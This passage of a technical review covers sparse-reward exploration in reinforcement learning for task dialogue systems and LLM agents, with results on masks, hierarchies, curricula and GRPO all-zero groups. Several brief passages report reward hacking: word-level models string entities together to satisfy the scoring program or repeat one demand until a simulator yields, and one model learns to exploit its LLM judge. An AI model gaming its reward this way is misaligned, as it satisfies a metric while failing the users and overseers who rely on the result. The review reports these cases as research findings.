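The phone system's 14 templates and its mask limit the choices at each turn. Williams and colleagues used the same approach for restaurant search. There, 16 templates covered everything the system could say in a set of synthetic dialogs, and 58 covered a set of dialogs with people. The mask consisted of a few common-sense rules. For example, the system could offer a restaurant only after receiving database results, and it could not ask for a detail it already had. All the code for this task came to about 250 lines.

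Removing the mask from the phone system slowed training, but Williams and colleagues give no figures. Casanueva and colleagues published figures for the PyDial tasks, and *Feudal Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management in Large Domains* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018) later tested a two-level Q-network on the same tasks. The table shows success rates with a mask and then without one, averaged over ten runs, after 4,000 practice dialogs in which the system always understood the user.

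| Training method | Cambridge restaurants (14 actions) | San Francisco restaurants (23 actions) | Laptops (38 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNAC, a policy-gradient method | 94.8% → 83.6% | 94.0% → 65.6% | 91.4% → 55.1% |
| A2C, a policy-gradient method | 89.3% → 75.5% | 58.3% → 45.5% | 57.1% → 26.8% |
| Gaussian process | 99.4% → 96.8% | 96.1% → 91.9% | 89.1% → 82.3% |
| Deep Q-network | 93.9% → 91.9% | 65.0% → 84.3% | 70.1% → 74.5% |
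| Two-level Q-network | 89.3% → 97.8% | 71.1% → 95.4% | 65.5% → 94.1% |

The policy-gradient methods lost the most performance without a mask, and eNAC's drop grew with the number of actions, as expected from the formula. The Q-networks mostly did better without a mask. When Casanueva and colleagues read the two-level network's dialogs, they found that it had overestimated the value of a wrong action and kept repeating it until the user ran out of patience. This is a fault in learning rather than search, and a smaller set of actions does not fix it. When errors corrupted 15% of the user's input, the two-level network did about equally well with and without the mask.

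A mask that forbids a necessary action makes success impossible. Suppose the phone system had the rule against asking for a detail it already has. If the name the user gave isn't in the directory, the system needs to ask for the name again, but the mask blocks the question because a name is already on record. The system then can't complete that call, however long it trains. In the training logs, this would look just like an exploration failure. A developer can catch the mistake by running example dialogs through the mask and looking for correct actions with zero probability.

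In the restaurant dialogs with people, the mask lowered the share of turns that the imitating network reproduced, from 54.0% to 53.1% in one version and from 55.6% to 52.7% in another. The recorded system sometimes broke the mask's rules, for example by reporting no matching restaurants without consulting the database, which may explain the drop. In the customer-support task, Williams and colleagues wrote no mask because any question could sensibly follow any other.

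Designers can also merge similar actions into one. In the Cambridge restaurant task, the system can give the user any combination of eight facts about a restaurant. Each of four informing actions therefore has $2^8$, or 256, versions, and 11 other actions bring the total to 1,035. Hand-written rules normally choose the facts, which leaves the policy with 15 actions. Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018), in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, trained a network on each set of actions. Learning was slower with 1,035 actions, but both networks reached a success rate of about 97%, even without a mask.

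By the simple formula, a specific sequence of five actions would come up once in 1.2 quadrillion random dialogs with the full set, compared with once in 759,375 with the merged set, so learning with the full set should have been hopeless. But many combinations of facts presumably satisfy the same user, so the formula greatly overstates the difficulty. The network also chose the kind of action and the facts separately, so what it learned from one combination partly carried over to others. The full set even gave better results when the system sometimes misunderstood the user. Weisz and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rules worked less well in this case because they chose facts according to the system's record of what the user wanted, which was then unreliable.

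### Booking a flight and a hotel

Suppose booking a trip takes four correct actions for the flight and then four for the hotel. The system has eight actions to choose from, four for each booking, and any wrong action ruins the booking in progress. The table shows how long a system that chooses at random would need to complete its first trip booking. In the rows with a reward for each booking, the system books the flight perfectly every time after its first success.

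| What the designer provides | Average dialogs until the first complete trip |
|---|---|
| One reward at the end, all eight actions always available | 16,777,216 |
| One reward at the end, only the four relevant actions available | 65,536 |
| A reward for each booking, all eight actions always available | About 8,200 |
| A reward for each booking, only the four relevant actions available | About 510 |

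The search times for the two bookings multiply when the only reward comes at the end, but add when each booking has its own reward. The gain comes from the extra rewards and the shorter lists of actions, so dividing the task without these would not help.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind. A top-level policy picks a subtask, such as the flight, and a lower-level policy picks actions until that subtask is finished. Both are Q-networks. The lower-level network receives the current subtask as part of its input and earns a reward for completing it. The top-level network learns from the reward for the whole trip and treats each subtask as one long action, so its fresher estimate is

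$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^N \max_{g'} Q(s', g')$$

where $N$ is the number of turns the subtask took, $r_k$ is the reward at each of them, and $g'$ runs over the subtasks that could come next. If the flight takes 15 turns, a single update can still carry value from the hotel back to the start of the flight. For the top-level policy, the trip is only two decisions long.

The two bookings also have to agree. The hotel room has to fit as many people as there are plane tickets, and check-in can't come before the flight lands. The system therefore keeps one record of the details for both subtasks.

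Peng and colleagues tested it with three types of simulated user. Type A had fixed requirements. Type B was flexible about the flight and wanted to discuss it first, and type C was flexible about the hotel and wanted to discuss that first. They trained each network ten times, then used 2,000 dialogs to test the best version from training.

| System | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, selected questions | 32.2% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
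| Hand-written rules, every question | 53.5% | 38.5% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary Q-network | 43.7% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Two-level Q-network | 63.2% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

When users could revise their plans, the ordinary network lost about nine points and the two-level network lost at most three. The two-level network also did better in 225 conversations with 12 people and switched less often between flight and hotel. However, both networks started with 100 dialogs from the shorter rule-based program in their replay buffers, so the experiment does not test whether a hierarchy can find the first success. Peng and colleagues added these dialogs because a network with few successes easily learned to end the dialog immediately. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra rewards.

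### Finding the subtasks in data

A person had to divide the trip into a flight and a hotel. In *Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the division from successful dialogs. They looked for hubs, which are states that many successful dialogs pass through by different routes. One user may give the destination first and another the date, but both dialogs reach a point where the system has found a flight.

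Their network reads a dialog state by state and predicts both the next state and whether a segment ends there. Because nobody has marked the right boundaries, training maximizes the probability of the dialog summed over every way of dividing it into at most four segments:

$$L(s) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_i p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

Here $\sigma$ is one possible division of the dialog $s$, and $\sigma_i$ is its $i$-th segment. During reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward whenever the network detects the end of a segment.

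Averaged over five runs, the system booked 64.6% of trips with these discovered subgoals and 64.9% with human-defined ones, while an ordinary Q-network booked 44.4%. In 196 conversations with real users, the two hierarchical systems had similar success rates, but users rated the one with human-defined subgoals significantly higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that the discovered subgoals made the system's behavior less consistent because they end when a probability crosses a threshold.

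The method needs successful dialogs before it can find any hubs. Tang and colleagues used 1,634 successful dialogs from a rule-based program that succeeded 32.2% of the time, so collecting them would take about 5,000 attempts. The method would find no hubs for a task on which no existing program ever succeeds.

The two-level network that Casanueva and colleagues tested in 2018 works without example dialogs or extra rewards. It splits each decision, rather than the conversation, into two steps. At every turn, a master policy first chooses between asking about or confirming a particular detail and doing something more general, such as offering a laptop. A second policy then picks the exact action. The same parameters are used for every detail, so practice in asking about a laptop's price also teaches the system how to ask about its weight.

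This leaves $H$ unchanged and does little for the first random attempts, but it gives the system fewer separate things to learn, which makes each success more useful. Without a mask, the network completed 94.1% of laptop searches, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary Q-network and 97.0% for hand-written rules. The rewards were the same sparse ones as in the original benchmark, so the improvement here can't come from extra rewards. Kwan and colleagues point out that such policies ignore constraints between subtasks, like the matching dates of a flight and a hotel.

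### Choosing a reply instead of each word

A system that writes its own sentences can treat every word as an action. Ten replies of 20 words each are then 200 decisions, each with thousands of options. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, shortened the sequence by having the system first choose a latent action, a code that determines roughly what the reply will express:

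$$p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is the code and $x$ is the reply. The system first learns to choose a code and turn it into words by imitating human dialogs. Reinforcement learning then changes only $p(z \mid c)$, the choice of code. The part that turns a code into words stays fixed, so the system keeps the language it learned from people.

The best versions used codes made of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. Searching these at random would be no easier than searching among words, but the system starts with a policy learned from people, and even an unusual code tends to produce a readable reply.

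Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on MultiWOZ and on DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation over how to divide a set of objects. BLEU measures how much the system's replies overlap with human replies.

| Measure | Words, before reward learning | Words, after | Latent actions, before | Latent actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: success rate | 61.0% | 79.1% | 57.4% | 79.2% |
| MultiWOZ: BLEU | 18.9 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 12.8 |
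| DealOrNoDeal: average reward | 3.75 | 7.61 | 2.65 | 7.27 |
| DealOrNoDeal: number of different replies | 109 | 5 | 58 | 202 |

Word-by-word training found reward easily. On MultiWOZ, the model learned to string together train numbers and places until the scoring program counted the request as answered. In the negotiations, it used only five different replies, repeating its demand for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner agreed. Each update changed the probabilities of individual words, and the reward did not favor readable sentences. Mixing in more imitation on MultiWOZ improved the language but limited the gain in success.

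Latent actions largely prevented this damage, but the experiment provides little evidence about long sequences. The MultiWOZ training replayed recorded conversations, so the user's next line stayed the same whatever the system wrote, and a bad reply could not derail the rest of the dialog. The negotiations were interactive, and the amount of exploration mattered in them. The average reward was 7.27 with a term in the imitation stage that kept the choice of codes varied, but only 4.23 without it, because the system then began reward learning favoring its top choices too strongly.

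Other methods soon beat the MultiWOZ result. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021) reached 87.3% on the same test, with a BLEU score of 19.1, in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*. Their method learned a reward for each turn from recorded dialogs, without exploring with a live user.

### Starting with easier goals

A curriculum changes the order in which the system practices goals, without changing its actions. Suppose the easiest goals need three right actions, the hardest need nine, and the system initially chooses at random among four actions at each turn. Its first success takes an average of $4^9$, or 262,144, dialogs if it starts with the hardest goals, but only 64 if it starts with the easiest. If it then performs each familiar action correctly 90% of the time, completing a goal with one additional action for the first time takes between five and ten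 dialogs on average. Working up to nine actions this way takes a total of about 108 dialogs, plus whatever practice the system needs to make each new action reliable.

Simulated users make it easy to control which goals a dialog system trains on, because the program chooses them. *Automatic Curriculum Learning With Over-repetition Penalty for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Zhao, Wang and Huang, 2020) sorts 128 movie-booking goals into 30 easy, 72 medium and 26 difficult ones, based on the number of details the user gives or asks for. A second Q-network, the teacher, picks the next goal and earns a reward when the booking system does better on that goal than it did last time. A penalty for choosing the same goal too often stops the teacher from collecting reward with goals the system has already mastered.

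In the most successful version, training moved to the next level once the success rate stayed at 50% or more for five dialogs in a row. This worked better than spending a fixed share of training on each level, and all versions learned better and more consistently than a system with randomly chosen goals. Saito's experiment is still the clearest evidence that a curriculum can overcome a total failure, because only the system that began with easier goals learned to handle the hardest ones.

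Counting details is a crude measure of difficulty, though. The call to Frank, who has no cellphone number, involves one name and one type of phone, just like an ordinary call, so it would be grouped with the easy goals.

Training can also start near the end of a dialog. Suppose a simulator restores a successful five-action call just before its last action. With 14 choices, the system finds that action after 14 attempts on average. The simulator then starts one action earlier, and so on back to the greeting. If the system retains each action it learns, learning the whole call takes about 70 attempts instead of 537,824. Policy gradient provably finds the best policy when episodes can start in any state, and these restarts bring training closer to that condition. The designer needs one successful dialog for the starting points, but the system doesn't have to copy that dialog's actions and may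 find a shorter ending.

### Who supplies the structure?

All of these methods build in knowledge that the system would otherwise have to discover. Peng and colleagues say that designing a hierarchy takes time and substantial knowledge of the task, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) lists the availability of reasonable subgoals as a major assumption of the approach. A wrong structure can also rule out the best policy. In a sample dialog from Tang and colleagues, the user brings up the hotel at turn 10, but the rule-based program keeps asking about the flight until turn 15 because its designer put the flight first. A learned policy with the same fixed order could not do better. The network that found subgoals in the data placed a subgoal boundary just before the user changed the subject.

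Discovering the structure, or taking it from the database as Casanueva and colleagues did, reduces this burden. The results with 1,035 actions also show that designers sometimes simplify more than they need to. The strongest reply is that a better policy is useless if training never finds it. Heeman's flight-search system learned better policies with the two stricter sets of rules than with no rules, although the stricter of the two did slightly worse, perhaps because it excluded some better policies.

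Restrictions also differ in how risky they are. Some are required anyway. For example, a bank's system must not show an account before the customer has logged in, however much reward that might earn. A curriculum excludes nothing permanently, as long as it ends with the full range of goals. A fixed order of subtasks is riskier because users may not follow it, so a designer has more reason to let the system learn the order.

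Language-model agents now use some of these ideas. A tool schema, which lists a tool's name and the type of each value it needs, is a kind of action template. As the model writes, software can also mask, or block, any word fragment that would break the schema. But a schema usually controls only the form of a call, so an agent can still cancel a booking before looking it up or fill in a valid but incorrect reservation number. The schema also doesn't reduce the number of steps in the task. Latent actions are much less common, and most reinforcement learning for language models still adjusts the probabilities of individual word fragments.

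## Does the problem remain when the policy is a large language model?

A large language model learns from a large amount of text before anyone trains it with rewards, so it doesn't start by choosing actions at random. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Tau-Bench's retail tasks before training it on them, and it completed 47.6%. If a task needs ten right actions in a row, that success rate corresponds to a 93% chance of choosing the right action each time, compared with 7% for the untrained phone system choosing among 14 templates. A language model therefore often has its first success within a few attempts.

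The success probabilities of the individual actions still multiply, though. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with mobile-phone support tasks that need one to twelve actions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven. A model that got each action right 93% of the time would have solved more than half of the eight-action tasks, so the longer tasks must also have contained harder steps, probably because they combine several faults. Both models date from April 2025 and stronger ones have followed, so seven actions is no longer a reliable limit.

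### A customer-service dialog as a training episode

In Tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that Modecrua and colleagues used, the system works for an airline or an online shop. It receives the company's rules in writing and acts through software tools. The airline database in τ²-Bench contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the system has six tools that read it and six that change it. The simulated customer follows a written instruction that the system can't see.

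Suppose a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The system may have to look up the customer's profile, search for flights, ask which one the customer prefers, confirm the details and issue the booking. The reward is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final database, so the system can ask its questions in any order. But booking the wrong flight gets a reward of 0, the same as booking nothing.

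The original benchmark also required the system to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement during training because they found that it interfered with learning the right tool calls. Some dialogs that would have counted as failures then counted as successes, which made the reward less sparse, but the system no longer had an incentive to state those facts.

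### When a whole group fails

The usual training method for such tasks is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it from the same expected return as the older policy-gradient methods. The weight on attempt $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage multiplies the gradient of every word fragment the model wrote in that attempt, just as $(R - b)$ multiplied every action in a phone call. The group's mean replaces a separate network that would have to estimate how well the model should do.

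The table shows the advantages for a group of four attempts.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No successes | 0 |

The last row is an all-zero group. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the four dialogs contribute nothing to the policy gradient. GRPO often includes a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model, so an update containing only all-zero groups could pull the model slightly back toward it.

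In the phone system, easy calls raised the baseline, so failures at hard calls added noise to the policy. GRPO computes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task, so when every attempt at a hard task fails, the failures don't add this noise.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts fails completely with probability $(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | All-zero groups, 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
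|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Larger groups help at a success rate of 5% but make little difference at 0.5%. The average success rate over many tasks can also be misleading. If a model succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others, its average is 5%, but about 91% of its groups of four will be all-zero.

GRPO gives a large weight to a single success in a group of failures. With 16 attempts, that success has an advantage of about 3.9. But the method also limits how far one batch can move the policy. In a common version, the incentive to make a word fragment more likely disappears once its probability has risen by 20%. A fragment with a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.001 can reach only 0.0012. Shen and colleagues note that this limit restricts rare, exploratory choices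 more than common ones.

### All-zero groups in practice

*SpeechGym* (2026) describes voice agents that practiced τ²-Bench tasks. With a reward only for the outcome, just 16% of their groups produced a gradient, and the program discarded the other 84%. The all-zero groups wasted computation, but the agents still improved.

Training can also stall completely. In *MAG* (2026), a model first learned from examples and then practiced on live websites. Ten training runs with ordinary GRPO produced no lasting gain, even with extra rewards, curricula and penalties. On most tasks, the model never succeeded even once. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes exploration as the central problem on hard tasks.

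A model can also miss one useful action while succeeding at many tasks. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studies a model that operates a computer from screenshots or by calling software tools. The model received a single reward after as many as 50 steps. The untrained model never called the harder tools successfully, so successful calls to them got no gradient, and changing the learning rate and other settings didn't solve the problem. If such a model can finish a task by clicking, its groups will contain successes, but none of them will make the missing tool calls more likely. Some runs of the phone system may have had a similar gap.

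### What reward learning adds to a pretrained model

If a model fails every attempt in a group, it might still succeed with more attempts or more turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure called Pass@(K,T) to separate these possibilities. It is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may take at most $T$ turns. Given $n$ recorded attempts with that turn limit, $c$ of them successful, the estimate is

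$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the record are all failures. If training only makes a model more reliable, the untrained model should catch up as $K$ grows. Earlier research had found this pattern on single-turn mathematics problems.

Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. The most relevant questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave the untrained and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The untrained model solved 77 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model missed and missed one that it solved, a difference that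 chance could easily produce.

The comparison with imitation is clearer. A third model, which learned to imitate example solutions to the same 200 training problems, solved only 73 of the test questions. Of the questions that only one of these two models solved, the reward-trained model solved nine and the imitation model solved one. Imitation had narrowed the range of questions the model could answer, even though the examples were correct.

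Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage for reward learning. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO with a group size of 16. The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128, as did models trained with two other algorithms. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter models succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

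| Task | Untrained, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake (a grid game) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Writing and correcting programs | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Calling software tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying a database | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

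The models trained on different tasks from those in the tests. What they learned from tasks they could sometimes complete evidently carried over to others, including some that the untrained model had failed repeatedly. The untrained model may still have had a small chance of solving these, since even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

To find out what had changed, Zhu and colleagues recorded attempts at command-line tasks and calculated how much probability the untrained model gave to each action. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own. The untrained model therefore gave a typical action of the trained model about a seventh of the probability it gave a typical action of its own. Over 20 actions, that difference multiplies to a factor of about $10^{17}$.

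They also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to everything written in an attempt, including the reasoning:

$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{untrained}}(r_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's full response at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before it. For the trained model's successful attempts, the sum reached about 228, so the trained model gave them roughly $10^{99}$ times the probability that the untrained model did. This ratio greatly overstates the change in the chance of success, because it applies to the exact wording of each attempt, and a model normally gives its own wording more probability than another model does. For the untrained model's successful attempts, the sum was 26, so the trained model gave even these more probability than the untrained model that produced them did, which is harder to explain by wording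 alone.

The trained models chose better actions than the untrained models after a mistake, but not in general. When Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same situations, the trained one did better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of game situations. When they first introduced a mistake on purpose, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. After these mistakes, the trained model went on to solve 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

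Recovering from a mistake takes extra turns, which may explain why the trained models lost their advantage when they had few turns. Varying the turn limit during training helped, raising the success rate with a quarter of the turns by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

These results come from tool, code and game tasks without simulated users. Recovering from mistakes may be less useful in customer service, where some can't be undone. A system can rewrite a program that fails its tests, but may be unable to restore a reservation it wrongly cancelled.

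### Two thousand example dialogs

Zhao and colleagues tested reward learning in customer-service dialogs. Before reward learning, they briefly trained their models to imitate examples, a stage that research on language models calls a cold start. (Lu, Zhang and Chen used the term for training without an imitation stage.) The examples were about 2,000 synthetic dialogs from nine settings. Human experts and another language model had checked the dialogs. In five settings, a language model also invented the tools' responses, while the other four used real software.

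The models then trained on Tau-Bench's own 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4o simulating the user. GRPO compared eight attempts at each task, each up to 30 turns long, and the only reward was 1 for completing the task. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each combination of stages. The first three columns are from τ²-Bench, and the last is from a separate test of multi-turn tool calls.

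| Training | Retail | Airline | Phone support | Other tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Imitation only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Reward only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Imitation, then reward | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 28.4% |

The most relevant result is in the third row, where reward learning without any example dialogs improved the model by 11 points on retail tasks and 17 on airline tasks. Unlike the untrained movie-booking system, the model already succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts.

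The scores overstate how well the training would transfer to new tasks. The retail and airline tests are revised versions of the tasks used in training. The models had not trained on phone support, where the full procedure raised the score by only 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues tested each model four times but do not report repeated training runs.

Imitation alone lowered the phone-support score for all three model sizes. The score of the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 19.1% to 9.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to habits that suited the settings in the examples but not phone support. Reward learning then raised the score to 21.8%, even though the model never practiced phone support. Zhai and colleagues found a similar pattern with search questions, and a phone system faces the same risk when its examples omit a branch.

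Zhao and colleagues' smallest model completed 12% of airline tasks after imitation. If these tasks had all been equally hard, all eight attempts would have failed on about 36% of them at the start. The real share was probably higher because some tasks are harder than others. But the share of tasks with eight failures fell steadily during training for every size of model, and the paper describes one task that went from eight failures to eight successes. A model can therefore fail all eight attempts at a task and still learn it later. Progress on other tasks can raise its chance of success, and each pass through the training tasks gives it another eight attempts.

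### How the simulated user limits what a system can discover

A system can learn to deal with a vague or impatient customer only if it meets one in training. MUA-RL uses GPT-4o as the simulated user in training, but GPT-4o behaves quite differently from people. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two, 29.0% of human turns were short, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's were. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%. A single system completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the most accommodating simulators. If the user volunteers every detail, asking careful questions earns the system no extra reward.

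Making the simulated user less informative seems an obvious remedy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested it by replacing random sentences in the user's replies with a marker indicating that the system could not hear them. The simulated user was not told which sentences were replaced. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

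| Users in training | Retail, complete replies | Retail, 40% missing | Bookings, complete replies | Bookings, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies did not prepare the system for them any better than training with complete ones. Mixing users who gave complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, did not help by more than the normal variation between runs, which was as much as 6.1 points across three runs with the same settings.

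A prompt that warned the system about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but success barely changed, so asking too little was not its only difficulty. Bao and colleagues also tried a bonus for recovering lost information. The bonus provided a signal that the task reward did not in only 2% to 7% of groups, so it was itself too sparse to change the system's behavior.

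Missing information also makes GRPO's comparison less fair. One attempt may fail because the user's travel date was lost, and another may succeed because the date got through, even if the system acted equally well in both. GRPO then discourages every action in the first dialog and encourages every action in the second. Bao and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write a short note before each action, recording what the task required, what information was missing and how the model was trying to get it. The program could then compare turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation.

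On booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, this method brought a 2-billion-parameter model to 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. Its three runs ranged from 75.7% to 77.4%. The model had first imitated 33 of its own dialogs, but that can't explain the gain, because ordinary GRPO reached only 62.5% from the same starting point. The improvement came from better credit assignment, which can't help when every attempt in a group gets zero reward.

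The required sequence can also be longer when the user has to carry out some of the steps. In τ²-Bench's phone-support tasks, the customer has to do things such as turn off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues compared this setup with one where the system also controlled the customer's phone. Having to guide a customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. A system in training must therefore discover both the right repair and an explanation that the simulated customer will follow.

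In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every participant in negotiations and other social conversations, instead of using a separate simulated user. The model's partners therefore changed as it learned, and participants often had conflicting goals. Another language model scored each participant on seven scales at the end of the conversation. Such scores can differ between two failed conversations, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 would be 0 for both, but the model also learned to exploit the scoring. The conversations did not involve tools or a database, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for customer service.

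Some all-zero groups may result from errors by the simulated user rather than the system's lack of ability. Barres and colleagues read conversations from τ²-Bench and found that the simulated user had made the task impossible in 13% of the airline dialogs and 12% of the retail ones, for example by asking for something that contradicted its goal. Independent errors at these rates would almost never spoil all eight attempts in a group, but errors caused by an ambiguous instruction can recur in every attempt.

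The reward can also differ from the customer's judgment. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered 70.6% of the dialogs with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these differences are legitimate, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the company's policy forbids. But a correct solution also earns 0 if the resulting database differs from the expected one. Before treating an all-zero group as an exploration failure, a developer should read a few of its dialogs to check that success was possible and would have earned a reward of 1.

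## What gets a language model started when every attempt fails?

Verma describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the starting model, and an automatic check gave no credit for partly correct answers, so every attempt in every group scored zero. Verma blames the choice to start with a task the model could never do and to offer no easier version to work up from. In this view, reinforcement learning can strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally but cannot teach it from nothing.

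The reward began to rise when training started with an easier task that became harder over time, with no change to the algorithm. Verma now checks before training that some groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to stop a run that has no such groups.

Such a check needs many attempts. Even eighty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, about a quarter of all groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

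A reward of zero can also have a trivial cause. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Verma's first run failed because a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model was learning steadily on competition mathematics even though it received no reward in about 70% of its training steps. Verma had drafted the order to stop that run, but the average reward in the steps with mixed results was 0.48.

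### Four methods that failed from zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether methods designed for rare rewards also work when there are none. Their task uses a star-shaped graph with ten branches, where each path from the center to a tip has ten points. The model receives a list of the graph's connections and a target at the tip of one branch. It can reason in writing before it gives the path from the center to the target, and it earns a reward only if the whole path is right. A system that picked a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would succeed one time in ten, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained never succeeded.

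They tried four methods, each for up to 1,000 updates or 24 hours, and gave the two slowest about five times as long.

| Method | How it is supposed to help | Success on the hard graph |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | A version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, used for comparison | 0% |
| VinePPO | Gives each step credit for how much it changes the chance of success | 0% |
| Progress rewards | Measures that change with a different model, called a prover | 0% |
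| Best-of-N training | Rewards at least one success among several attempts, to encourage variety | 0% |

All four methods learned a small version of the task with three branches and three points per path, on which the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the methods themselves, so without this result, a programming error could have explained the failures.

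VinePPO estimates the chance of success, $V$, by completing the answer three times from the point before a step and three times from the point after it. The step's credit is the difference:

$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

If all six completions fail, the credit is $0 - 0 = 0$. The method rewards each step separately, but it calculates those rewards from final successes, which the model never achieves.

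Progress rewards have the same problem if the prover always fails too. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore used trained provers that solved the hard graph about 65% or 85% of the time. About half of the steps received nonzero credit with the weaker prover and 60% with the stronger one, but the model still never succeeded. Its answers often became repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. A step that lets a capable model finish the path may not help a model that can't continue from there.

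Best-of-N training fails for another reason. With $N$ attempts and a failure probability of $p$, it gives failed answers the weight

$$g^-(p) = \frac{N(1-p^{N-1})}{1-p^N}$$

which approaches $N-1$, or 7 for the eight attempts used here, as $p$ approaches 1. Unlike GRPO, the method therefore changes the model even when every attempt fails, but only by pushing it away from what it wrote. Nothing indicates what would be better. On a medium-sized graph that Dr. GRPO could learn, this also led to endless repetition. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

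### Which easier tasks help?

Prakash and Buvanesh then left Dr. GRPO unchanged and added easier graphs to the training data, in equal proportion to the hard ones.

| Easier graphs added | Did the model learn the hard graph? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
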